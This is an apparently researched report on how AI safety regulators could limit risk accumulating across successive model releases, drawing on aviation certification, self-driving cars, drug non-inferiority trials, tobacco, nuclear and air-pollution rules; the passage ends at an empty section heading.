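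Boeing had fitted new engines, changed the structure to hold them, and added software called MCAS. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. The reviewers say it developed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

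The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how this happened and found that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the results "catastrophic". In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In March 2016, it gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

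Hours after Boeing approved that redesign, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee's staff found it unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing also had a financial reason to present the MAX as very similar to the 737 NG. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older model. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so if the FAA had found the two aircraft different enough to require that training, it could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

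A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In both crashes, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover. FAA (2022), the agency's summary of its own review, lists the use of one sensor, the repeated commands and the software's power over the stabiliser as its first three safety issues.

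The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But the rule did not adequately address the cumulative effects of changes, how systems work together, or how pilots respond to them. Manufacturers did not have to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The review also found that some regulations and methods for dealing with these problems already existed, but the FAA and Boeing had applied them to the MAX only in part or not at all.

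The amendment process was only part of the cause. MCAS was new, so the rule did not exempt it from examination, and Roll Call reports that reviewers found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about it. A review for a completely new certificate might have failed in the same way if the FAA had not known how powerful the software had become. However, reviewing the whole aircraft afresh would have given the FAA more occasions to ask how pilots trained on the older 737 would react to MCAS.

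Congress responded in December 2020 with an aircraft certification law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. This addresses the missing information about MCAS. The reviewers had also recommended judging every change "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective" and setting criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety requirements. But the main rule, as in force in August 2026, still applies the newest regulations only to the change and the areas it affects.

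The comparison was misleading because the aircraft was assessed largely part by part, while the danger came from the combination of new software, a single sensor and pilots who didn't know the software existed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assessing a model, its tools and its safeguards separately. French law is stricter, because under STRMTG's guidance, evidence that each part of a metro is safe is not enough to show that the whole metro is safe.

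### Self-driving cars and human drivers

People already drive, and society already tolerates the deaths that result, so a regulator can require a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver. This standard is often called a **positive risk balance**, meaning the cars prevent more harm than they cause.

The benchmark for a self-driving car depends on which human drivers the regulator compares it with. Suppose all drivers have an average of 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, but sober, attentive drivers have only 60. A self-driving car with 75 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the higher standard. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without those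 vehicles.

A positive balance can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. If deaths among people in cars fell from 80 to 40 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, the total would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians would be worse off and would have had no say.

France applies GAME to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles and lorries on set routes or in set zones. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), the reference should normally be another automated road system with two years of satisfactory service, so the developer of a shuttle can't simply compare it with the average driver. If no such system exists, the developer must carry out a detailed risk analysis. This avoids arguments about which human drivers to use as the reference, but developers can make little use of comparison for the first systems of a new kind.

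The French guide also requires a separate safety analysis of every route, because traffic, speeds and the mix of road users vary. Even an operator that changes only one component has to show that the whole system is still at least as safe, a kind of check the 737 MAX didn't get.

### How many miles are enough?

The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

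One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. A small fleet can't drive that far before release, so its developer has to measure something more common than deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its cars with human drivers on injuries and airbag deployments. In a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, its researchers analysed 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They matched the human benchmark to the same locations and to similar vehicles and roads. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

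This is strong evidence about injuries, because the whole interval is far from zero. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would be involved in only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 54% chance of recording none.

The human crash rate is the most disputed part of comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers, because people don't report all their crashes. Suppose human drivers have 10 minor crashes per million miles and report 4 of them, while a driverless fleet has 6 and reports them all. The fleet crashes 40% less often, but appears to crash 50% more often. Researchers can adjust the human figure for missing reports, but a critic can then argue that the adjustment is too large. Crashes that set off an airbag are harder to hide, so comparisons of these are more reliable.

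The human benchmark should also match the fleet's roads and weather, because human crash rates differ between motorways and city streets, and between dry weather and snow. If a fleet drives only in mild weather, a benchmark that includes winter roads will make it look safer relative to human drivers than it is. Critics can point out that Waymo employees chose the benchmark, although other researchers can check the work where the crash reports and mileage are public.

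Software updates are a further problem because a company may change its software many times while driving 50 million miles over several years. The total mileage then covers many versions, and a serious fault in the newest one might not show up in it. To rely on the whole record, the company needs separate evidence that no update made the car less safe.

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is informative because the harm is visible and researchers can count it in the same unit for both. Police reports record many of the crashes that people cause, and companies know how far their cars have driven. Nobody has similar counts for the misuse of AI models.

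## How much can small permitted increases in risk add up to?

If a developer compares each new model with its last one, and each may be slightly riskier than the one before, the total risk can keep growing even though every model passes its comparison. This **ratchet problem** arises because the benchmark moves with every release. When regulators compare self-driving cars with human drivers, the benchmark stays roughly fixed, because human drivers don't become more dangerous each time a self-driving car is approved.

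Let *R*₀ be the first model's risk and *m* the margin. After *n* releases, the newest model's risk can be as high as:

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ + *n* × *m*

A margin limits how much risk each release can add, but not the total increase over many releases. Suppose the first model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, and each later release may be up to 0.3 percentage points worse than the one before. After ten more releases, the rate could reach 4%. After only two, it could reach 1.6%, which would exceed the margin if that release were compared with the original model.

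If the permitted increase is a percentage of the previous model's risk, it compounds with each new model. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. If each new leader had been 5% riskier than the one it replaced, risk would have multiplied by about 2.3 (1.05¹⁷). Increases of 2% would have multiplied it by 1.4, and increases of 10% by about 5. Nobody has measured the real percentage, so these figures show only what such a rule would allow.

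A model that is worse by the full margin rarely passes a sound non-inferiority test, so it is hard for a developer to use the whole margin every time. If the developer runs just enough prompts to give an equally safe model a 90% chance of passing, a model worse by half the margin passes about 37% of the time. With four times as many prompts, the worse model passes about 90% of the time. More testing therefore gives a more accurate result but also lets a developer use up more of the margin at each step.

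### Noisy tests and several developers

Risk can grow faster if developers only check that a new model is not significantly worse than the last. In these invented results, each developer's test uses 500 prompts:

| Model | Harmful answers | Failure rate | Significantly worse than the previous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2% | |
| Second | 20 | 4% | No |
| Third | 33 | 6.6% | No |
| Fourth | 49 | 9.8% | No |

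The fourth model fails almost five times as often as the first, and a direct comparison of the two would easily detect this. The last model in a series can therefore be noticeably worse than the first even if no model is noticeably worse than the one before it.

Careless testing has a similar effect because it makes two products look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants in a drug trial take the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If ten treatments were tested, each worse by the full margin, the chance of accepting at least one would rise from about 22% to between 57% and 65%. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its product sent some of the new model's test prompts to the old model.

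The number of steps also depends on the number of developers. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, with a margin of 0.3 percentage points and a starting rate of 1%. If each developer compares its models only with its own previous one, each can reach 1.6% after a year. If they all compare with the riskiest model on the market, each of the ten releases can be a step up, and the rate can reach 4%. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this "risk creep".

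### Has drift happened in medicine?

Medical researchers have studied the same problem since at least 2003 under the name **biocreep**. One company shows that drug B is at most a set margin worse than drug A, another shows the same for drug C against B, and eventually a drug that barely works could win approval. If each new drug had half the effect of the one before it, the fourth new drug would have about 6% of the original's effect.

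Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 drug trials. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one with the largest estimated effect, and the new drug had to keep at least half of the old one's effect. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions and counted the chains in which at least one ineffective drug was approved. They counted a drug as ineffective if patients on a placebo would have the bad outcome at no more than 1.1 times the rate of patients on the drug.

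The table gives the highest rate they found under each condition:

| Condition | Chains that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6% |
| Effects vary randomly from trial to trial | 13% |
| Effects decline steadily | 16% |
| Effects decline, and new drugs tend to be weaker than the current best | 23% |
| As above, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the old drug | 44% |

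(The paper's text gives 48% for its worst case, but none of its tabulated results is above 44%.)

When effects stayed constant, drift was often negligible. In six of the nine settings with the smaller trials, at most 1% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and the comparison drug's effect tended to fluctuate rather than decline steadily. Larger trials reduced the rate further. They helped less when effects declined, because a larger trial can't correct a wrong assumption about how well the old drug still works. Even with five times as many recorded outcomes per trial, up to 10% of chains then approved an ineffective drug.

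Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined one setting with declining effects and found that the chains that led to approval of an ineffective drug tended to start with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect. In half of these chains, the first ineffective drug did not appear until the ninth trial or later. A chain of AI models could likewise look sound for several releases before anyone noticed a problem.

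In the simulations, trying to choose the comparison drug that would make approval easiest made little difference, because a company couldn't know the drugs' true effects. An AI developer may have more success with this tactic, since it can easily test several possible reference models and pick the riskiest.

The conditions that caused the most drift in the simulations are plausible for AI. An old model's safeguards become less effective as attackers find new jailbreaks, much as the drugs' effects declined. New models also tend to be more capable than earlier ones, so each will tend to be more useful to an attacker unless safeguards improve at the same rate.

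For drugs, evidence from actual trials is more reassuring. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala et al., 2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The typical margin allowed the risk of a bad outcome to be 31% higher on the new treatment than on the old one, and three successive increases of that size would more than double the risk. But on average, patients on the new treatments had almost exactly the same risk as patients on the old ones (a ratio of 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.978 to 1.010).

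That average doesn't rule out drift in particular chains. Of the 130 treatments that passed, 42% did slightly worse than the old treatment in their trial. Soonawala and colleagues note that biocreep could occur if two or three such results came in a row, with each new treatment becoming the next comparison. They didn't trace any chains, and say that their study provides no evidence for or against biocreep. Companies may also have left unfavourable trials unpublished, which would make the new treatments look better than they were.

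Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, asked how much protection the margins themselves gave. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials, including some from trial registers, which are less affected by publication bias. They then simulated each trial 10,000 times under three assumptions about how many new treatments are truly worse than the old one:

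| Assumption | Worse before testing | Worse among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 36% |
| Moderate | 69% | 52% |
| Pessimistic | 84% | 68% |

The tests removed some of the worse treatments in every case. But under the moderate assumption, slightly more than half of the treatments that passed were worse than the ones they were compared with. "Worse" includes tiny differences, so the figures don't measure how much benefit patients would lose. The outcome depends heavily on what companies submit for testing. The test improves the average if new products are as likely to be better as worse, but it may only slow the decline if most are worse.

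Biocreep is a more immediate worry where companies compare each generation of a product only with earlier ones. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, gives coronary stents and replacement heart valves as examples. Their trials often allowed a bad outcome to be more than 1.5 times as common with the new device. *A victim of its own progress* argues that the risk is "not theoretical" for drugs that prevent migraine, because several similar drugs are already on the market. Neither article measures any loss of benefit. The ASR artificial hip, which descended from 95 earlier devices, clearly failed, but one bad design may explain the failure better than many small losses.

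### When the yardstick changes too

The calculations so far assume that the margin and the tests stay the same, but developers can revise the safety frameworks that set them. If the margin started at 0.3 points and grew by 10% with each release, ten releases could add 4.8 points instead of 3. Every model would still comply with the framework in force at its release.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the developers. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how strongly it binds (as when "will" becomes "may"), what the developer discloses or what happens as a result.

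Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, that share falls to a little under half. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, but the 75% figure doesn't show that frameworks became 75% weaker, or even weaker overall.

Zhu also compared the revisions with what developers said about them. Developers published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions, while xAI published none for its four. The accounts did not identify 64% of the changes, including cases where an account named the general subject but not what had changed. If those cases count as disclosed, the figure is 30%.

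Some examples bear directly on the ratchet problem:

- **Google DeepMind** had a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 the comparison became "historical rates", and the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions. The new wording has no number and no fixed dates, so a developer could compare progress with years in which AI had already sped it up.
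- **Anthropic** dropped its requirement for comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which had made small improvements count towards a full assessment. Its announcement described a new schedule of reports every three to six months but didn't say that the old trigger had gone.
- **OpenAI** had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version only allowed for outside evaluations at OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.
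- **Meta** replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models in its high-risk category, and stated the change openly. Meta's revised text still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones on the strict reading (70% compared with 52%), but the difference almost disappears on the lenient reading (33% compared with 30%). This is weak evidence that developers conceal bad news, and Zhu doesn't claim that they do. The people who write the announcements may instead be more interested in what they have added.

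Language models did much of the classification, and no person classified the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules. When two other language models reclassified a sample, they agreed closely with him on whether commitments had become weaker but much less on whether developers had announced the changes. The finding on weakening is therefore more reliable than the exact rates of unannounced changes. It also holds when any single developer is left out, with the figure staying between 67% and 78%.

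A weaker commitment also doesn't prove that a model became riskier. A developer can improve its safeguards while loosening its written policy, and some old commitments may have been impractical. Revisions also vary in direction. When Google DeepMind revised its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, only 38% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. But loosening a framework makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer's models are gradually becoming riskier.

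### Can the steps cancel out?

The strongest reply to the ratchet argument is that new models are sometimes safer than old ones. Developers learn from attacks, improve their filters and fix known faults. If these gains offset the permitted increases in risk, total risk need not rise, however many comparisons a developer makes.

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and each release is equally likely to raise or lower that rate by 0.3 percentage points. After ten releases, the expected rate is still 5%. A single chain of releases would typically end about 1 point above or below that, whereas ten increases in a row would add 3 points. A test that blocks some of the worse models would push the average below 5%. Gladstone and Vach found this under their optimistic assumption, and it fits the average result for published drug trials.

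Cancellation works less well if the older models stay available. An attacker can choose the riskiest model on the market, so a safer release doesn't offset an earlier, riskier one. In the same example, the riskiest of the 11 models would have a failure rate of about 5.6% on average, compared with 5% for the newest. A developer can avoid this by withdrawing its old models, unless their weights are public.

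Capabilities are also less likely than safeguards to go up and down, as the steep gains on AISI's hacking tasks suggest. Later models therefore pose less misuse risk only if their safeguards improve enough to outweigh their new capabilities, which is possible for closed models but much harder for open ones.

Developers could find out whether the steps cancel out by running the same tests on every model in a series, including the first. Comparing the last model with the first would take much less data than measuring each step. If the true failure rate rose from 1% to 4% over ten releases, in steps of 0.3 percentage points, a test with 4,100 prompts per model would miss the first step about three times in four. With the same test, the difference between the first and last models would be almost nine times its standard error.

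As in any comparison of two models, the developer would have to use current attack methods, test each model as customers use it and allow for growth in use. For a developer's own models, the main burden would be keeping the old models and rerunning the tests. To measure drift across the whole industry, developers would have to test one another's models, or let an outside body do it, with each company's safeguards in place.

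## Can fixed reference points or risk budgets limit the total?

Regulators have two main ways to limit the total from small permitted increases in risk. With a **fixed anchor**, developers compare every new model with one reference that doesn't change after each approval. With a **risk budget**, each release may add some risk, but a cap limits the sum of the increases.

Under a fixed anchor, no model's risk can exceed *R*₀ + *m*, the anchor's risk plus one margin, however many models developers release. If the anchor lets 1% of attacks succeed and the margin is 0.3 percentage points, the tenth release can let at most 1.3% succeed, compared with up to 4% under a moving reference. A fixed anchor also keeps testing errors from accumulating, because a bad model that passes by luck doesn't become the next reference.

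However, the anchor limits the risk of each model but not their combined harm. Ten models that are each within one margin of the anchor can do more harm than one such model if together they attract more users or attackers.

### Tobacco and the 2007 date

US tobacco law uses a fixed date as its reference point. Before 2009, companies could change their cigarettes without telling anyone. *Tobacco Industry Abuse of the Substantial Equivalence Pathway* (Berman, Reisinger and colleagues, 2023) cites industry documents showing that Winston King Size cigarettes changed more than 90 times between 1954 and 1981. A 2009 law let products on sale on 15 February 2007 stay on the market and required the FDA's permission for new or changed ones.

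The easier way to get permission is to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" (a phrase Congress borrowed from device law) to a reference product. The new product must have the same characteristics as the reference, or differ only in ways that don't raise different questions of public health. Otherwise, the company must show that selling the product is appropriate for protecting public health, which depends partly on how many people might start or stop smoking.

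The FDA has enforced the date in some cases. Its *Brief Summary of “Not Substantially Equivalent” Determinations* (2014) lists inadequate evidence of a valid reference among the reasons the agency refused products.

But the reference point can move. The Federal Register (2021) summary of the FDA's 2021 rule describes the aim as showing equivalence to a product on sale on the 2007 date. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Required content and format of an SE Report*, also accepts a comparison with any product the FDA has previously found substantially equivalent. A company can therefore compare cigarette C with B once the FDA has found B substantially equivalent to A.

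Berman and colleagues worry most about filter ventilation, the tiny holes that mix air into the smoke. Ventilation makes smoke seem milder, so smokers may wrongly conclude that the cigarette is safer. In 2021, the FDA said that a change of 11 percentage points or less would probably be acceptable. It relied on a 1980 industry study, which found that a 12-point change affected smokers' perceptions, but another industry study had found an effect at 8 points.

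In 2018, Berman and colleagues measured ventilation of 4.6% in Marlboro Black and 37.6% in Marlboro Menthol Gold. Three changes of 11 percentage points would cover that difference, so a company could in principle turn one kind of cigarette into the other without a full review.

Berman and colleagues didn't find a chain of approvals like this, but they did find large changes. Between 2018 and 2020, ventilation rose by about 10 to 14 points in all four Marlboro Black varieties they tested. In a wider sample of popular cigarettes, it rose by at least 5 points in 6 and fell by at least 5 points in 11. They could not find FDA authorisations for many of these changes, but they caution that the agency's public database may be incomplete. Because the changes went in both directions, they are better evidence of weak control than of steady drift.

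Companies can also choose among thousands of reference products. In January 2019, the FDA authorised a modified Marlboro Black Label after comparing it with a different product, Marlboro Blend No. 27, which had identical ventilation. The FDA didn't check whether the new Black Label differed from the old one. Berman and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer, Philip Morris, chose this reference to avoid a full review, but they note that the old Black Label may have been ineligible as a reference because it wasn't legally on sale.

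Berman and colleagues want the FDA to require a comparison with the current version of the same brand. This would stop companies from switching references, but the reference would change with each new version, so a regulator would also need to compare the new product with the 2007 one. An AI rule that accepts any model on sale by a certain date as a reference, as the EU Code does, gives developers a similar choice of references.

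The FDA also fell so far behind that it abandoned its review of about 1,500 applications. An AI regulator would need enough staff to check each comparison, or its fixed reference point would go largely unenforced.

The date favors makers of ordinary cigarettes over makers of e-cigarettes, which are less harmful. Almost no e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States in February 2007, so their makers can't use the easier route that cigarette makers can. Lauterbach (2015), an industry consultant, wrote in *Can US FDA substantially equivalent predicates be developed without knowledge* that some small companies also had nothing on sale on that date to compare with. Berman and colleagues oppose moving the date but accept that the complaint about e-cigarettes has some merit.

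The tobacco anchor is also a deadly product. At best, a comparison with the cigarettes of 2007 stops cigarettes from becoming worse.

### Nuclear plants and the limit on each change

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines limits on each change with a ceiling on the total. When the operator of a nuclear plant wants to change something its licence covers, such as how often it tests a valve, engineers can estimate the effect on **core-damage frequency**. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide that operators may follow voluntarily, sets these limits:

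| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radiation early.

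The guide limits the sum of the changes only by capping a plant's total risk. A plant that starts at 2 in 100,000 could make eight changes that each add just under 1 in 100,000 before it reached the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The smallest changes may be a gap, because 80 changes that each add just under 1 in 1 million would add almost as much without anyone having to calculate the total.

Tracking is meant to close that gap. An operator's risk model for a new request should already include the effects of past changes, and the operator must list any that it doesn't yet include. If a request comes close to a limit, the operator should also discuss the cumulative effect of earlier changes, the trend in the plant's risk and whether a smaller increase in risk could bring the same benefit. If there are signs that a plant's total is well above 1 in 10,000, the guide says the focus should be on lowering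 it.

The NRC describes the lines between the categories as "intentionally blurry" and keeps some discretion to approve a request near a limit. It is stricter with operators that approve their own changes, who can't treat a limit as met if their figures exceed it. The distinction is useful for AI because developers usually approve their own comparisons.

The NRC issued the first version of the guide in 1998. The January 2018 revision, still the newest on the NRC's list of guides in April 2026, has the same thresholds.

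It is much harder to tell whether the total risk has stayed below the ceiling. American reactors have run for roughly 2,700 reactor-years since 1998 without a core-damage accident. That record shows with 95% confidence only that the average frequency is below about 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which is eleven times the ceiling. The NRC therefore must rely on engineers' models, which it acknowledges can't capture some influences on risk, such as how well an organisation is run.

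### Air pollution and the increment

The US Clean Air Act contains a true budget, which limits how much dirtier the air may become in areas that already meet the national health standards. Regulators measure the permitted rise, called an **increment**, from a baseline concentration that they generally fix when a company first applies for a permit to build a large new source of pollution in the area.

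For fine particles, the 24-hour increment is 9 micrograms per cubic metre in most places and 2 in large national parks and similar protected areas. The total must also stay within the national standard of 35. In an ordinary area, the concentration could therefore rise from a baseline of 20 to 29, but from a baseline of 30 it could rise only to 35.

Large new plants use up the increment, as does growth in traffic and small businesses after the baseline date. Permits usually go to whoever applies first, so one power plant can take most of the increment unless the state holds some back. When none is left, the next applicant has to cut its own emissions or arrange reductions at an existing source. Closing an old plant can free up room for a new one.

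Tracking how much increment remains has been difficult because regulators mostly estimate it with computer models. North Dakota and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed for years over whether power plants had used up the sulphur dioxide increment in protected areas such as Theodore Roosevelt National Park. Their answers depended partly on which emissions data they put into the model.

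Even a small addition of pollution could cause a violation in an area close to its limit. The EPA had nevertheless written a rule that excused companies from a full analysis if their own pollution would be below a "significant impact level". In 2013, a federal appeals court struck it down after the EPA conceded that the rule gave permit authorities no discretion to look further.

### A budget for AI releases

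Suppose a regulator uses a model that lets 1.0% of attacks succeed as its anchor, and allows later releases to add 0.5 percentage points in total. The ceiling is 1.5%. A developer then plans three releases, each replacing the last and each adding 0.2 points:

| Release | Success rate | Moving reference, margin 0.2 | Fixed anchor, margin 0.2 | Budget of 0.5 | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
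| First | 1.2% | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.4% | Passes | Fails | Passes | 0.1 |
| Third | 1.6% | Passes | Fails | Fails | 0.1 |

The developer could still release the third model if it strengthened the safeguards enough to bring the rate down to 1.5%.

For a single developer that replaces its model with each release, a budget of 0.5 points sets the same ceiling as a fixed anchor with a margin of 0.5 points. A budget is more useful when several developers share it or when the regulator also limits each release. A limit of 0.2 points per release, for example, would prevent one model from using up the whole budget.

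The regulator would do better to track the budget in expected successful attacks than in success rates. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, the anchor's 1.0% success rate gives 100 successes and the ceiling gives 150. If attempts double, the anchor's rate gives 200 successes, which exceeds the budget even though no model has become worse.

### Who keeps the ledger

Several proposals describe risk budgets within one organisation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a budget that the developer can divide among capabilities. A developer that wants its model to code better might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and updates the estimate of how much each has used as new data come in.

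Budgets like these can't limit the industry's total risk, because each company has its own. If ten developers each kept their risk of causing a disaster to 1% a year, and those risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6% a year.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. They argue that governments and the public should decide how much is acceptable, because competition pushes companies to cut corners. The same pressure would give a company a reason to record its releases as smaller steps than they are, so an outside body should keep a shared ledger. That body would need access to each company's test results and some knowledge of attackers, which Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed to gather.

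The European AI Office is probably the nearest candidate to manage a shared risk budget, since it receives developers' reports on the most advanced models. But the EU Code has each developer judge its own risks and sets no combined limit for all developers.

### How developers could share one allowance

Sharing a budget is partly a political problem. If five developers split 0.5 points equally, each gets 0.1, which is too little for any of the three releases in the example, and a sixth company gets nothing. If the allowance goes to whoever applies first, as with air pollution, developers have a reason to rush. An auction would avoid both problems, but the seller of the permits would get the money while everyone else bore the risk.

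Whichever method a regulator chooses, a developer needs some freedom in how it stays within its share. Caputo and colleagues describe a system in which developers choose from a menu of safeguards whose effects and costs are known, which could encourage them to find cheaper and better safeguards. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards whatever they cost, which Caputo and colleagues think might be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. At present, researchers have measured few safeguards' effects well enough to include them in a risk budget, which favours requiring some safeguards outright.

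### Whether a retired model gives its risk back

A developer that withdraws a closed model should get credit for any resulting drop in risk, which may differ from the share of the risk budget the model originally used. Suppose three models with attack success rates of 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.5% are on sale, and attackers use whichever works best. Withdrawing the 1.5% model lowers the rate to 1.4%, so the credit should be 0.1 percentage points. Withdrawing the 1.2% model leaves the rate at 1.5%, so it should earn no credit. A rule that returned each model's original allowance would let developers earn credit by withdrawing models that no attacker was using.

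A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so the model permanently uses up its share of the risk budget. That share may grow if someone finds a new way to improve the model or strip out its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing released models when attackers gain new skills or techniques, or when new methods make old models more capable. To save work, evaluators could group older models that are likely to respond in the same way and test one from each group.

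### When the test is less precise than the step

A budget is hard to keep if the steps are smaller than the measurement error. Suppose a developer tests the anchor and the first release with 4,100 prompts each and finds success rates of 1.0% and 1.2%. The difference has a standard error of about 0.23 points, more than the 0.2-point increase the developer wants to record. The true step could be anywhere from a small improvement to an increase of 0.65 points, which would exceed the whole budget.

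One answer is to count the upper end of the interval against the budget. The release would then fail, and the developer would have a reason to test more thoroughly. With 52,000 prompts for each model, the amount counted would fall to about 0.33 points. But the second release, at 1.4%, would count for about 0.53 points measured from the anchor and would still fail. Under this cautious rule, only one of the three releases would fit within the budget.

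Caputo and colleagues similarly recommend safety buffers that grow with measurement error and the severity of the risk. The NRC instead starts from the average estimate and expects operators to check whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the answer. Using the average is suitable when outside engineers have reviewed the operator's risk model, but it would let an AI developer benefit from careless testing.

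Regulators can also keep measurement errors from accumulating by comparing every release directly with the anchor. If a developer instead measures three steps with new data each time and adds the results, the standard error of the total is about 1.7 times that of one step. Direct comparison would require the developer to rerun the anchor on its current tests and check whether the anchor has become easier to attack.

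### Harms that don't add up

A single budget also needs a common unit for different harms, and there is no obvious one for economic damage, deaths, manipulation and loss of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them. Standard methods exist, such as a weighted sum, but little research has examined whether they work for AI. Some risk-management practices also allow a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another.

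A simple solution is to give each kind of harm its own budget and forbid transfers between them, so that better protection against fraud can't make up for more help with pathogens. French metro rules do something like this by not allowing a drop in pedestrian accidents to offset an increase in derailments.

Even within one budget, the right way to combine risks depends on the type of harm. Adding them up is roughly right for accidents and for small risks of losing control. For misuse, adding overstates the total when attackers can switch freely between similar models, and can understate it when they combine models with different strengths.

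### What happens when the anchor gets old

A fixed reference can stop being informative as models and the world change. If the anchor model could never complete an attack on a corporate network and every new model can, every new model will fail the comparison. The anchor then acts as a ban on the capability, whether or not the regulator intended one, and does not help decide which safeguards would be enough. A new model can also pass when it should fail if the developer relies on old tests that miss its abilities.

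If companies fix the security flaws that an old model could exploit, a new model with the same skills does less harm than the old one did. Static baselines in AI frameworks, such as the technology of 2023, don't account for changes like this.

A regulator could deal with this through periodic full assessments. The EU Code already requires one at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. The newly assessed model could then become the anchor, but the regulator would have to carry over only the unused part of the budget. In the example, a developer that had used 0.4 of its 0.5 points would have 0.1 left under the new anchor. If the regulator granted a new 0.5 points with each new anchor and changed anchors every two years, the success rate could rise from 1.0% to 3.5% in ten years.

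A reference could also have an expiry date, after which nobody could rely on it without a new assessment. This would fix a weakness in the EU Code, under which a mid-2025 model can remain a reference indefinitely unless someone finds reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. An expiry date would be easier to change than the tobacco date. When an e-cigarette company argued that the FDA should have moved that date, the court replied that Congress had set it and the agency couldn't ignore it. Companies will lobby to move any date that is easy to change, so the rules for replacing a reference should be set in advance.

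### An absolute threshold as a backstop

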